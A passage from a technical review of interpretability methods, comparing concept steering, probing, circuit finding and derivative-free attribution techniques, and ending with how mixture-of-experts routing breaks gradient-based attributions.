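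The detection score is the probability that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each generated text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low. The table gives averages over two layers in each model, except for prompting and LoRA, which do not act on a particular layer.

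| Method | Derivatives through the network | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | No | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | No | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | No | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Supervised steering vector | Yes | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |
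| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Differences of means, probes and ReFT-r1 detected concepts about equally well, and none of the gaps between them was statistically significant. The task may be too easy to show differences between them, because a classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma, scored 0.914. Integrated gradients, applied to a classifier trained on the activations, scored 0.426, which is worse than guessing.

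ReFT-r1 was much better at steering than the activation-only methods. It learns one direction that both detects the concept and makes the desired responses more likely when added to the activations, and training it to do the second requires backpropagation through Gemma. But the supervised steering vector, which is also learned by backpropagation, had the lowest steering score, so training with gradients does not guarantee good steering. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, did slightly better than ReFT-r1. Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, scored higher than all of these methods and uses neither gradients nor internal activations.

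The results for autoencoders have since improved. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. The test was more favourable than the original because it kept only the 50 best matches among features that already looked suitable for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that combining features with similar representations steers better than statistical selection alone.

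Results also depend on the setup. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic feature steering in Llama 3.1, but its success varied with the layer, steering strength and context, and they had difficulty distinguishing features on similar themes. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small addition to Gemma-2-2B, called a shift adapter, for each of the 500 concepts. The adapters scored 0.867 for steering, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. Wu and colleagues had measured only about 0.64 for LoRA on the same model, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

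### Finding variables and circuits

Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding a variable inside a network. They copied the selected part of an activation from one input to another and counted how often the output changed, or stayed the same, as expected. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The carry results are for Llama-3.1-8B and the others for Gemma-2-2B.

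| Method | Role of network gradients | Position of the correct answer | A city's continent | A city's country | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Learn directions | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | Choose neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 47 (58) |
| Autoencoder features | Choose features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 38 (55) |
| Principal components | Choose components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 37 (56) |
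| Whole activation | None | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on these tasks, and autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. Copying the whole activation uses no gradients and gets about half of the city questions right, as expected, because the tested attribute should change in half of the tests and stay the same in the other half. The comparison does not show how well features chosen from recordings alone would perform, since every method that selected part of an activation used gradients to do so.

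A high score can also come from finding the wrong variable. On pairs of addition problems where only the carry differed, DAS appeared to find the carry in Llama's middle layers, but it failed completely on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues think it had found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed along with the carry in the first set of pairs.

Later methods raised the scores but still relied on gradients. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on two nonlinear extensions of DAS. For Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler one raised the average for a city's continent from 75% to 84% and for its country from 58% to 70%, but did not improve the result for the carry. They warn that a flexible nonlinear method may construct a variable that the network does not have. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by local regions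 instead of a single set of directions. Its method, MFA, beat the unsupervised methods on the benchmark and often steered better than autoencoders, but it also used a learned mask to find variables.

Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how much its circuits' behaviour differed from the full network's. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits scored about 0.7. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, edge attribution patching with gradients averaged along a path scored between 0.01 and 0.04 for four language models. Information flow routes, a method that only reads activations, keeps connections where the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. It scored between 0.42 and 0.83, which was worse than random for two of the models.

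Overwriting activations gave mixed results. Exact patching of each edge scored 0.02 for GPT-2 Small but 0.49 for the half-billion-weight Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they used fewer examples for patching, which takes much longer to run. They also note that testing edges one at a time misses interactions, though this affects attribution patching too. Gradient-based methods may therefore have done better partly because they made it practical to use more data.

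### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a unit is on exactly when a sentence is in the past tense, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe would predict the tense perfectly, even though overwriting the unit would never change the output.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) points to the same problem in neuroscience. Researchers can use activity in much of the visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. The usual remedy is to overwrite the information and check whether later processing changes as expected.

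A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) found in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* that the information a probe detects may not come from training at all. They studied SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet (a network that learns to build varied, high-scoring objects step by step). SynFlowNet builds molecules from purchasable ingredients using known chemical reactions, and its developers had trained it to produce molecules with high drug-likeness scores. A S and colleagues recorded a vector of 256 numbers for each of 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes for eleven properties. The probes explained 99.6% of the variance in molecular size and 59% of the variance in drug-likeness, and they perfectly identified which molecules contained halogens.

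Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, which rules out memorisation. But probes that used standard chemical descriptors, computed without a neural network, did almost as well as probes that used SynFlowNet's activations, or better. With molecules split at random into training and test sets, the activations scored at most 0.036 higher (on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the descriptors scored higher for four properties.

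A S and colleagues then ran the same molecules through a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations predicted every property about as well as the trained network's, with a difference of at most 0.036. For drug-likeness, the untrained network's activations explained 58.1% of the variance and the trained network's explained 58.6%. Training did change the network, since the untrained version cannot generate good molecules, but the probes did not detect what it had learned. They mostly measured information that was already in the input and survived the network's processing. The comparison used only one set of random weights, but the gap is so small that using other sets is unlikely to make it important.

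The same study shows why researchers have to be careful when interpreting autoencoder features. An autoencoder with 1,024 features, of which 64 were active on average, had separate features for iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine, but most features changed when the researchers retrained it from a different random starting point. The average cosine similarity between the best-matching features was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random directions, and only 2.7% of features had a match above 0.5. The researchers did not test whether an autoencoder trained on the random network would also find the halogen features.

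Among the substantial effects, removing a feature from the reconstruction affected the probe for the related property about 8 to 23 times as much as the other probes. This shows that the probes depend on the feature, but not that SynFlowNet does. Testing that would require changing the feature and letting the network choose its next step, which the researchers could not do because the trained weights no longer exist.

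### Recordings of binary states

Methods that need no derivatives still assume that each state is a vector of numbers, that properties correspond to linear directions, that only a few features are active at once, that many samples are available, and that researchers know where and when to record. A layer whose units output only 0 or 1 is a test case for these assumptions. Its possible states are the corners of a cube with one dimension per unit.

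The difference of means is easy to interpret for binary states. If a unit is on in 80% of positive examples and 30% of negative ones, its entry in the difference vector is 0.5. Units that store one of several unordered symbols are harder to handle, because the average of symbols 2 and 4 is not symbol 3. Researchers would first have to give each symbol its own entry of 0 or 1.

Linear directions can miss information in binary states. Suppose a property is present when exactly one of two units is on. The positive states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the negative states are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If all four are equally common, the positive and negative states have the same mean, (½, ½), so the difference between the means is zero. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four states correctly. Adding the product of the two units as an input lets the probe classify all four, but a layer of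 1,000 units has 499,500 such products.

How much this matters depends on the type of unit in the next layer. A threshold unit responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear probe can detect any property that a single threshold unit in the next layer can. A logic gate can test in one step whether exactly one of its inputs is on, so in a network of gates, a linear probe may miss information that the next gate uses.

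Sparse autoencoders also rely on features adding up, but features of binary units do not always add up. Suppose one feature turns on units 1 and 2, and another turns on units 2 and 3. When both are present, the state is (1, 1, 1), but the sum of the two features is (1, 2, 1). The autoencoder can lower both feature activations to ⅔, which gives (⅔, 1⅓, ⅔), or learn an extra feature for the combination. In this example, rounding the output to the nearest valid state recovers (1, 1, 1). Binary states might therefore be better suited to an autoencoder that passes its output through a sigmoid, so that it predicts the probability that each unit is on.

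Sample size also matters for binary states. With 72 positive and 72 negative recordings, the difference of means for a unit that is on half the time has a standard error of about 0.08, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few for principal components on their multiple-choice task. In a very small layer, more recordings can stop adding new states. Ten binary units, for example, have only 1,024 possible states.

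Choosing where to record is difficult even in ordinary networks. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with differences of means, the score was 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. In systems whose units change at different times, researchers must also choose when to record. Most units in a spiking network are silent at any instant, so a single snapshot may miss the relevant activity.

### Steering binary states

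Binary states cause the most trouble for steering, because h + αw usually contains values other than 0 and 1, which the units cannot output. Intermediate values have no meaning in a network of logic gates, but a simulation can still use them if the next layer consists of threshold units. A unit in that layer with incoming weights v receives v · h + α(v · w) instead of v · h, which has the same effect as lowering its threshold by a fixed amount, α(v · w). As α increases, the layer's output stays the same until one of the units crosses its threshold, and then that unit's output jumps.

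Alternatively, researchers can round the steered vector to the nearest corner. With the state (0, 0, 1) and the steering vector (0.6, 0.3, −0.2), rounding leaves the state unchanged until α reaches about 0.83, when the first unit switches on. The second switches on at about 1.67, and the third switches off at 2.5. Increasing α therefore produces a series of flips, starting with the units that differ most between positive and negative examples.

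This still needs no derivatives, but it gives researchers less control over the strength, and the flipped units may form a combination the network never produces. Copying the whole state from a real positive example avoids invalid combinations within the layer, but it also copies everything else the state represents. This is why copying whole activations did poorly at separating a city's continent from its country.

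## Estimating influence without derivatives

Researchers who can't get useful derivatives from a network can still change an input, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. They can do the same with internal activations if they can overwrite them. The drawback is that the number of runs usually grows in proportion to the number of components, though it grows far more slowly when only a few components matter.

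### Removing components

Occlusion replaces one component at a time with a neutral value, such as zero or a grey square, and measures how much the output falls:

- score of component i = f(x) − f(x with component i replaced)

For n components this takes n + 1 runs. Activation patching is the same operation with a replacement value from another real run.

In the two-input threshold network, the gradient at (2, 1) was (0, 0) and the output was 7. Occlusion by setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output to 2, so x₁ scores 7 − 2 = 5. Setting x₂ to 0 doesn't change the output, so x₂ scores 0, although raising x₂ to 2 would switch a unit off. Occlusion finds effects the gradient misses, but only for the replacement the researcher tries.

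Grouping pixels or tokens reduces the number of runs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, but only 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Liaw and colleagues measure how likely a language model would have been to write the same response without a given token or larger piece of the prompt. Scoring a 1,000-token prompt by its 40 sentences takes 40 runs instead of 1,000, but each score then applies to a whole sentence.

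Occlusion scores don't generally add up to the total effect. The earlier function returns x₁ + x₂, plus 5 if the sum is at least 1.2, so its output at (1, 1) is 7. Removing either input lowers the output to 1, so each input scores 6. The scores total 12, but removing both inputs lowers the output by only 7.

### Sampling Shapley values

Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging a component's effect over all the sets of other components that could already be present. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, gives the formula behind SHAP. Let v(S) be the output when the components in S have their actual values and all others have baseline values. Then:

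- φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

For the function with the jump, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 3.5, and x₂ has the same score. The two scores add up to 7, which includes the jump of 5 that integrated gradients missed.

The exact calculation takes 2ⁿ runs, which is about a million for 20 components and 10³⁰ for 100, so researchers usually sample instead. They put the components in a random order, start from the baseline, restore one component at a time, and record each change in the output. Averaging over m random orders takes m(n − 1) + 2 runs, because all orders share the same first and last run. With 100 components and 1,000 orders, that is 99,002 runs. The scores from each order add up to the full change in output, so completeness holds exactly for any number of orders.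 The individual scores have a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√m. Kernel SHAP, a popular sampling method, instead fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for random sets of components.

### Finite differences

Occlusion and Shapley values measure the effects of large changes. Finite differences estimate the gradient itself from small ones. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, compare two versions, where eᵢ changes only component i and σ is the size of the change:

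- forward difference: [f(x + σeᵢ) − f(x)] / σ, with n + 1 runs in total
- central difference: [f(x + σeᵢ) − f(x − σeᵢ)] / 2σ, with 2n runs in total

Their analysis treats f as a smooth function plus an error of at most ε. If the gradient of the smooth function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the forward version's total error is at most √n × (Lσ/2 + 2ε/σ). This bound is lowest at σ = 2√(ε/L). With L = 1 and ε = 0.000001, the best σ is 0.002 and the bound is 0.002√n. The central version takes almost twice as many runs, but for a comparably smooth function its bound is about 19 times smaller.

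Berahas and colleagues point out that the error ε can be the gap between a jumpy function and a smooth approximation to it, as well as rounding or random noise. Suppose many threshold units together produce a staircase that rises by 0.01 whenever the input rises by 0.01. With σ = 0.001, a forward difference gives a slope of 0 nine times out of ten and a slope of 10 otherwise. With σ = 0.5, the slope is always between 0.98 and 1.02. Finite differences can therefore recover the overall trend of a network whose derivative is zero, as long as its steps are small compared with σ.

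### Smoothing a jump with random noise

Researchers can also change all the components at once in a random direction. In the following estimator, each uⱼ is a list of n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from a normal distribution:

- g = (1/N) Σⱼ [f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x)] / σ × uⱼ

This takes N + 1 runs, and N can be any number. Engineers use similar estimators, called evolution strategies, to train networks.

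The estimator works on functions with jumps because its target is a smoothed version of f. Averaging f over the random noise gives a smooth function F, whose gradient depends only on values of f:

- F(x) = E[f(x + σu)]
- ∇F(x) = (1/σ) × E[f(x + σu) u]

The second line follows from the first in three steps:

1. F(x) is a weighted average of f over all points y, with weights from a bell curve centred on x.
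2. Moving x shifts the bell curve, which changes the weights smoothly. The values f(y) stay the same, so nobody has to differentiate f.
3. The derivative of the bell curve is the curve itself times (y − x)/σ². Writing y as x + σu turns this factor into u/σ.

The estimator also subtracts f(x), which leaves the average unchanged because u has mean zero. Berahas and colleagues note that the variance would otherwise grow without bound as σ approaches zero.

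The noise width σ determines which function the gradient describes. In the earlier example, the threshold unit adds 5 to the output when its input a reaches 0.7, and a is currently 0.4.

| Noise width σ | Slope of the smoothed output | Runs that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000006 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.3 | 4.03 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 2 in 5 |

The slope is largest when σ equals the distance to the threshold, which researchers usually don't know in advance. With much less noise, almost no run reaches the threshold and the estimate is zero, as with a backward pass. With much more noise, the step becomes a gradual rise with a small slope. Even the largest slope does not give the true effect of a patch. When a is raised from 0.4 to 1.0, the estimated effect is 0.6 × 4.03 = 2.4, but the true effect is 5.

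Smoothing also biases the gradients of functions that were already smooth. The function x³ has a slope of 3 at x = 1. After smoothing, the slope is 3 + 3σ², which is 3.03 for σ = 0.1 and 6 for σ = 1.

### Fitting a local linear model

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, creates many variations of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model g to the results:

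- minimise (1/N) Σ π(x, a) [f(a) − g(a)]² + Ω(g), summed over N variations a

The weight π is larger for variations close to x, and Ω penalises complicated models. If g is linear, its coefficients are the scores. LIME takes N runs. A linear model of n components has n + 1 unknowns, so N must be at least n + 1 unless the penalty narrows the possible solutions.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared a simplified version, C-LIME, with a gradient method. C-LIME adds normally distributed noise to x and fits a linear model without weights or a penalty. The gradient method, SmoothGrad, adds the same noise and averages the gradients at the noisy points. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in expectation. With noise of width σ, both give component i the score:

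- cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

This is also the gradient of the smoothed function F, so C-LIME and the random-direction estimator estimate the same quantity. More noise makes the scores more stable. If the gradient never exceeds G, moving x by a small distance changes either explanation by at most G/(2σ) times that distance.

Perturbation and gradient methods can differ on average for networks with jumps, so Galinkin goes too far in taking the result to mean that the average difference between them is not meaningful. The proof for SmoothGrad uses Stein's lemma, which relates the covariance to the average gradient and requires a function without jumps. For the threshold unit in the table, SmoothGrad averages gradients that are all zero and returns 0, while C-LIME with σ = 0.3 returns 4.03 on average.

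SmoothGrad also needs fewer samples than C-LIME. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with log n for SmoothGrad and with n log n for C-LIME. Both methods needed far fewer samples in the experiments than the bounds suggest, but SmoothGrad still converged faster. Its advantage is not surprising, since a gradient contains n numbers and an output only one.

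### The cost of high dimensions

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular gradient. In *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025) state that the cosine similarity between a single-direction estimate and the true gradient is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. They estimate weight gradients and use forward-mode differentiation to get the slope along each direction, but the geometry is the same for activations and for slopes estimated from function values.

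If the function is smooth and σ is small, averaging N directions raises the cosine similarity to about √(N/(N + n + 1)), so reaching 0.9 takes about 4.3n directions.

| Components | Cosine similarity, one direction | Runs for a similarity of 0.9 | Runs for forward differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 430 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 43,000 | 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 4.3 million | 1,000,001 |

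With a million components, a single estimate is less than a tenth of a degree from perpendicular to the gradient. In every row, a backward pass is equivalent to two to five forward passes.

Forward differences do better than random directions, which overlap and so partly repeat each other's measurements. Berahas and colleagues proved that random-direction methods need a number of runs at least proportional to n for comparable accuracy, and their simulations showed that the constant of proportionality is considerably larger than for finite differences. They conclude that random directions have no advantage for standard optimisation. However, n random directions at right angles to one another have the same error bound as forward differences.

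Finite differences take fewer runs if researchers know roughly which directions the gradient lies along. In small networks that classify short one-dimensional signals, with layers of 128 or 512 units, Wang and colleagues found that about ten directions captured most of the gradient with respect to a layer's activations. With ten such directions for a layer of 128 units, finite differences would take 11 runs instead of 129. Wang and colleagues derived their directions from the next layer's weights and the slopes of its ReLUs, so their method would not work for threshold units.

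### Searching for a few important components

If only a few components matter, researchers can find them by testing components in groups. Suppose only one of a million components affects the output. Researchers divide the components into three groups, patch each group as a whole, and repeat with the group that has an effect. After 13 rounds of three runs each, or 39 runs, one component remains. Kramár and colleagues chose three groups because splitting into B groups takes a number of runs proportional to B/ln B, which is smallest at B = 3 among whole numbers.

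A simpler version uses fixed blocks. With 10,000 components in blocks of 50, patching every block takes 200 runs. If four blocks have an effect, testing their members individually takes another 200. Either version can miss two components in the same group with effects of +5 and −5, because the effects cancel. It can also waste runs on a group whose effect is the sum of many tiny effects.

Patching random sets is another option. Each set includes every component with probability p, and a component's score is a difference between two averages:

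- score of i = average effect of the sets with i − average effect of the sets without i

RISE works similarly, applying random masks to an image. Each run helps estimate every component's effect, so the number of runs needed depends more on the noise than on the number of components. For example, suppose ten of 10,000 components each have an effect of 1, the others have none, and the effects add up. After 900 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to pick out the ten.

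Real effects do not simply add up. Kramár and colleagues show that if pairs of components interact, a component's score is off by p times the sum of its interactions with the others. They used 0.01 and 0.03 for p because larger values consistently did worse.

Kramár and colleagues tested blocks, repeated splitting and random sets as alternatives to attribution patching on the Pythia models. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects, including the passes to confirm each one by patching it. All three alternatives beat patching components one by one in random order. Attribution patching did better still, even on an unrelated pair of prompts, where it was only somewhat less effective than usual. They prefer ordinary patching for whole layers, but recommend the alternatives if there are too many layers and token positions to patch individually.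 They suggest blocks for a single pair of prompts and random sets for many pairs, because each run with random sets can use a different pair.

Sparse regression gets more out of the same random sets. The simple difference of averages treats the effects of all other components as noise, whereas regression estimates every effect together. If mⱼ lists which components set j includes (1 for included, 0 for not) and yⱼ is the measured effect, researchers choose the scores w and a constant b to:

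- minimise Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − w · mⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The last term pushes most scores to exactly zero. If the effects add up and only k of the n components have nonzero effects, compressed sensing theory puts the number of runs needed at a modest multiple of k ln(n/k). For ten important components among 10,000, this expression is about 69, so a few hundred runs should be enough, compared with 10,001 for one-at-a-time patching. Liaw and colleagues list a method of this kind among existing ways to find which parts of a prompt influenced a response.

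### Circuit search with sampled sets

Sampling sets of components can also reveal effects that appear only when several components change together. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 Small's backup heads for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Patching the main heads as a group had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Also holding random sets of later components at their original values, so that they could not compensate, raised the main heads' effect to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

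They describe two ways to turn such experiments into a ranking. The first draws random sets of heads, patches each set, and compares the sets that include a given head with sets of the same size that do not. It needs only forward passes, but it required too much compute for Llama-3.1-8B. The second, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head an adjustable score that determines how often the head is drawn, and it starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. It performs real patches in its forward passes but updates the scores by backpropagating through the language model, so it would not work on a network of threshold units.

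Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings on five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much patching the circuit damaged the task, how much performance remained when they patched everything else, and the damage to the task minus the average damage to other tasks. All three scores give small circuits extra weight, and higher is better. JuntaLearner used one configuration per model in this comparison.

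| Method | Derivatives through the model | Damage | Performance kept | Damage minus side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | Yes | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head | No | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged along a path | Yes | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Patching each head separately was practically as good as JuntaLearner and better than either form of attribution patching. Choosing JuntaLearner's settings separately for each task raised its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54. The main benefit of gradients was speed on the largest model. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching took 97. On the two smaller models, however, patching was two to eight times faster.

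Learning which sets to test does not require gradients through the model. Let pθ(S) be the probability of drawing set S, which depends on adjustable numbers θ, and let R(S) be a reward calculated from forward passes. Then:

- ∇θ E[R(S)] = E[R(S) ∇θ log pθ(S)]

This is the smoothing identity for discrete choices. A component is either in a set or not, but the average reward varies smoothly with the probability of including it. With a single component, the average is qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀, where q is the probability of including the component, R₁ is the reward with it and R₀ is the reward without it. The slope with respect to q is R₁ − R₀, which is what patching measures.

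*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye et al., 2026) uses this approach to find circuits among the 476 attention heads and MLPs of Qwen3-1.7B. A separate, trainable policy proposes a set of components. The method then replaces the activations of all other components with those from another prompt and checks whether the output distribution stays close enough to the original. The policy receives only a pass or a fail for each proposal.

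Tsui and colleagues score each proposal against the others in its batch, because rewarding every pass would favour large sets and adding a size penalty would lead the policy to a single small circuit. If adding components never breaks a circuit, every set that contains a passing set also passes. A proposal gets credit only for the larger sets that no other proposal in the batch accounts for, so dropping an unnecessary component increases its credit and duplicates get none. On logical formulas with about 18 known solutions each, the method found 12 on average, while policies rewarded only for passing found none.

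For three school and university subjects in Qwen3-1.7B, the search found 14, 10 and 8 different circuits, with median sizes between 49 and 67 components. In the first subject, only 7 of the 189 components used appeared in every circuit, so a method that returns one circuit can mislead readers about which components are necessary. At the same circuit size, neither edge attribution patching nor a mask trained with gradients found a set that passed the test. A greedy search that removes components one at a time found a passing circuit, but only one per subject. The comparison favours the two successful searches because they used the test to choose their circuits. In real networks, adding a component can break a circuit, contrary to the assumption behind the credit rule. Tsui and colleagues therefore counted a circuit only if removing any one component made it fail.

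### Finding the image that excites a unit most

Feature visualisation asks what a unit responds to by searching for the input that activates it most. In an image network, researchers usually start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image in the direction of the gradient:

- x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

Here h is the unit's activation and η is the step size. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, 500 steps take as long as 1,500 forward passes. Researchers usually add penalties or small random shifts to keep the image from filling with high-frequency patterns that people cannot interpret. If threshold units lie between the image and the unit, the gradient is zero and the image never changes.

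Neuroscientists have the same problem with living neurons, whose responses they can record but not differentiate. Carlos Ponce and colleagues (2019) instead used an evolutionary search to find images that strongly activate neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. They showed a monkey a set of synthetic images, recorded how strongly a neuron fired for each, and used a genetic algorithm to recombine and mutate the images that made it fire most. The resulting images contained complex combinations of shapes, colours and textures. Some resembled animals or familiar people, and others had no obvious category.

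Ponce and colleagues searched over the inputs to a generative network, which turns 4,096 numbers into an image. Searching over pixels would have been impractical, because a 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. By the 1/√n rule, a random change to the network's inputs has a typical cosine similarity of 0.016 with the best direction, compared with 0.0026 for pixels. The generator also makes most candidates look like plausible textures and objects rather than noise. But the search can only find images that the generator can produce, so the result partly reflects the generator's training.

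Evolutionary search can select among candidate images only if they score differently. A neuron's firing rate provides these differences, but a threshold unit outputs 0 for every image that fails to switch it on. In an artificial network, researchers can instead rank the images by the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. This sum changes in steps if the earlier units also have thresholds, but the search can still progress as long as random changes to the image are large enough to move the sum from one step to the next.

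## Expert routing and sampled tokens: discrete steps in current language models

Forward-only methods are also useful for ordinary language models, because many of them contain discrete steps that gradients cannot pass through. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many expert subnetworks. Language models also generate text by picking one token at a time and adding it to the input. Researchers often hold these choices fixed and differentiate everything else, but the resulting gradients leave out the effect of changing a choice.

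### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer layer's single MLP with many MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This lets developers add weights without adding much computation per token. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, give the usual form. For a layer input x:

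1. The router computes a score for every expert: zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ.
2. It keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), summed over the experts in S. All other experts get a weight of 0.
4. The layer's output is Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

Suppose a router picks two of three experts, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0.9 and whose outputs, before weighting, would add 1, 3 and 8 to a logit. It picks the first two with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer adds 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3 ≈ 1.5. If the third score rises just above 1, the third expert replaces the second and the total jumps to 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 8 ≈ 2.9. Below that point, the derivative of the total with respect to the third score is zero.

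The derivatives with respect to the other two scores are not zero, because the weights of the chosen experts vary smoothly. As in the earlier example of a program with a branch, the gradients look normal but omit the effect of choosing different experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that standard training treats the chosen set as fixed during the backward pass, so the derivatives apply only away from the boundaries where a chosen expert and a rejected expert have equal scores.

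*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that the choice of experts stays the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest rejected one. In the example, the gap is 0.1, so the limit is 0.05.

The size of a jump depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ. Tran Huu and colleagues measured one jump in a small image classifier that picks 4 of 32 experts. The difference in output did not shrink to zero as they made the step across the boundary smaller. They chose a point with a large jump, so the measurement shows that such jumps exist but not how large they usually are.

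They also propose letting experts just below the cut-off contribute with a weight that fades to zero. In a language model that normally used two experts per token, this raised the average to about 2.5 and lowered the test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.52 to 34.35. The output is then continuous, but a narrow fade behaves like the steep sigmoid in the patching example, and a gradient taken outside the fade still doesn't reflect the change ahead.

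### Integrated gradients with changing experts

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how routing affects integrated gradients in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Nguyen applied the method to the logit of each token in the model's answers to 60 questions, with a baseline of all-zero token vectors. To check completeness, Nguyen calculated the unexplained share, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the logit, as a percentage of that change.

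Nguyen ran the method in two ways. In the first, the router chose experts again at every point on the path. In the second, the experts chosen for the real input stayed fixed, and only their weights varied. The table gives the median unexplained share.

| Steps along the path | Experts chosen afresh | Experts frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing the experts lowered the unexplained share for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so this is good evidence that routing causes much of the gap. The 17% that remains with frozen experts must have another source. That share was still falling, so 200 steps were probably too few even for the smooth parts of the path. If jumps were the only cause, the gap with changing experts would settle at a fixed size as the steps got finer, but it rose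 and then fell. In pilot runs on two other models, Nguyen again found a large, unstable gap that changed substantially with freezing but did not settle near zero.

The scores were still useful for ranking tokens. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the ranking did better than random orderings for 91% of the explained tokens. When Nguyen hid the tokens and revealed them in that order, it did better for 78%. Beating a random order is a weak test, but the size of the unexplained share was only weakly correlated with passing it (−0.26 and −0.22), so a large unexplained share is a reason to distrust the sizes of the scores but not necessarily their order.

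Freezing the expert choices also changes what the scores measure. At the all-zero baseline, the frozen model still uses the experts chosen for the real question, even if the unfrozen model would never choose them there. The scores therefore show how each token affects the output with those experts fixed, and they leave out any effect a token has by changing which experts are chosen.

### Predicting what happens when an expert is swapped

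Routing causes similar problems for attribution patching. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which use 8 of 256 and 8 of 128 experts per layer, respectively. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers. They measured the change in the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest competitor. Each replacement alters the input to later routers, which may select different experts as a result.

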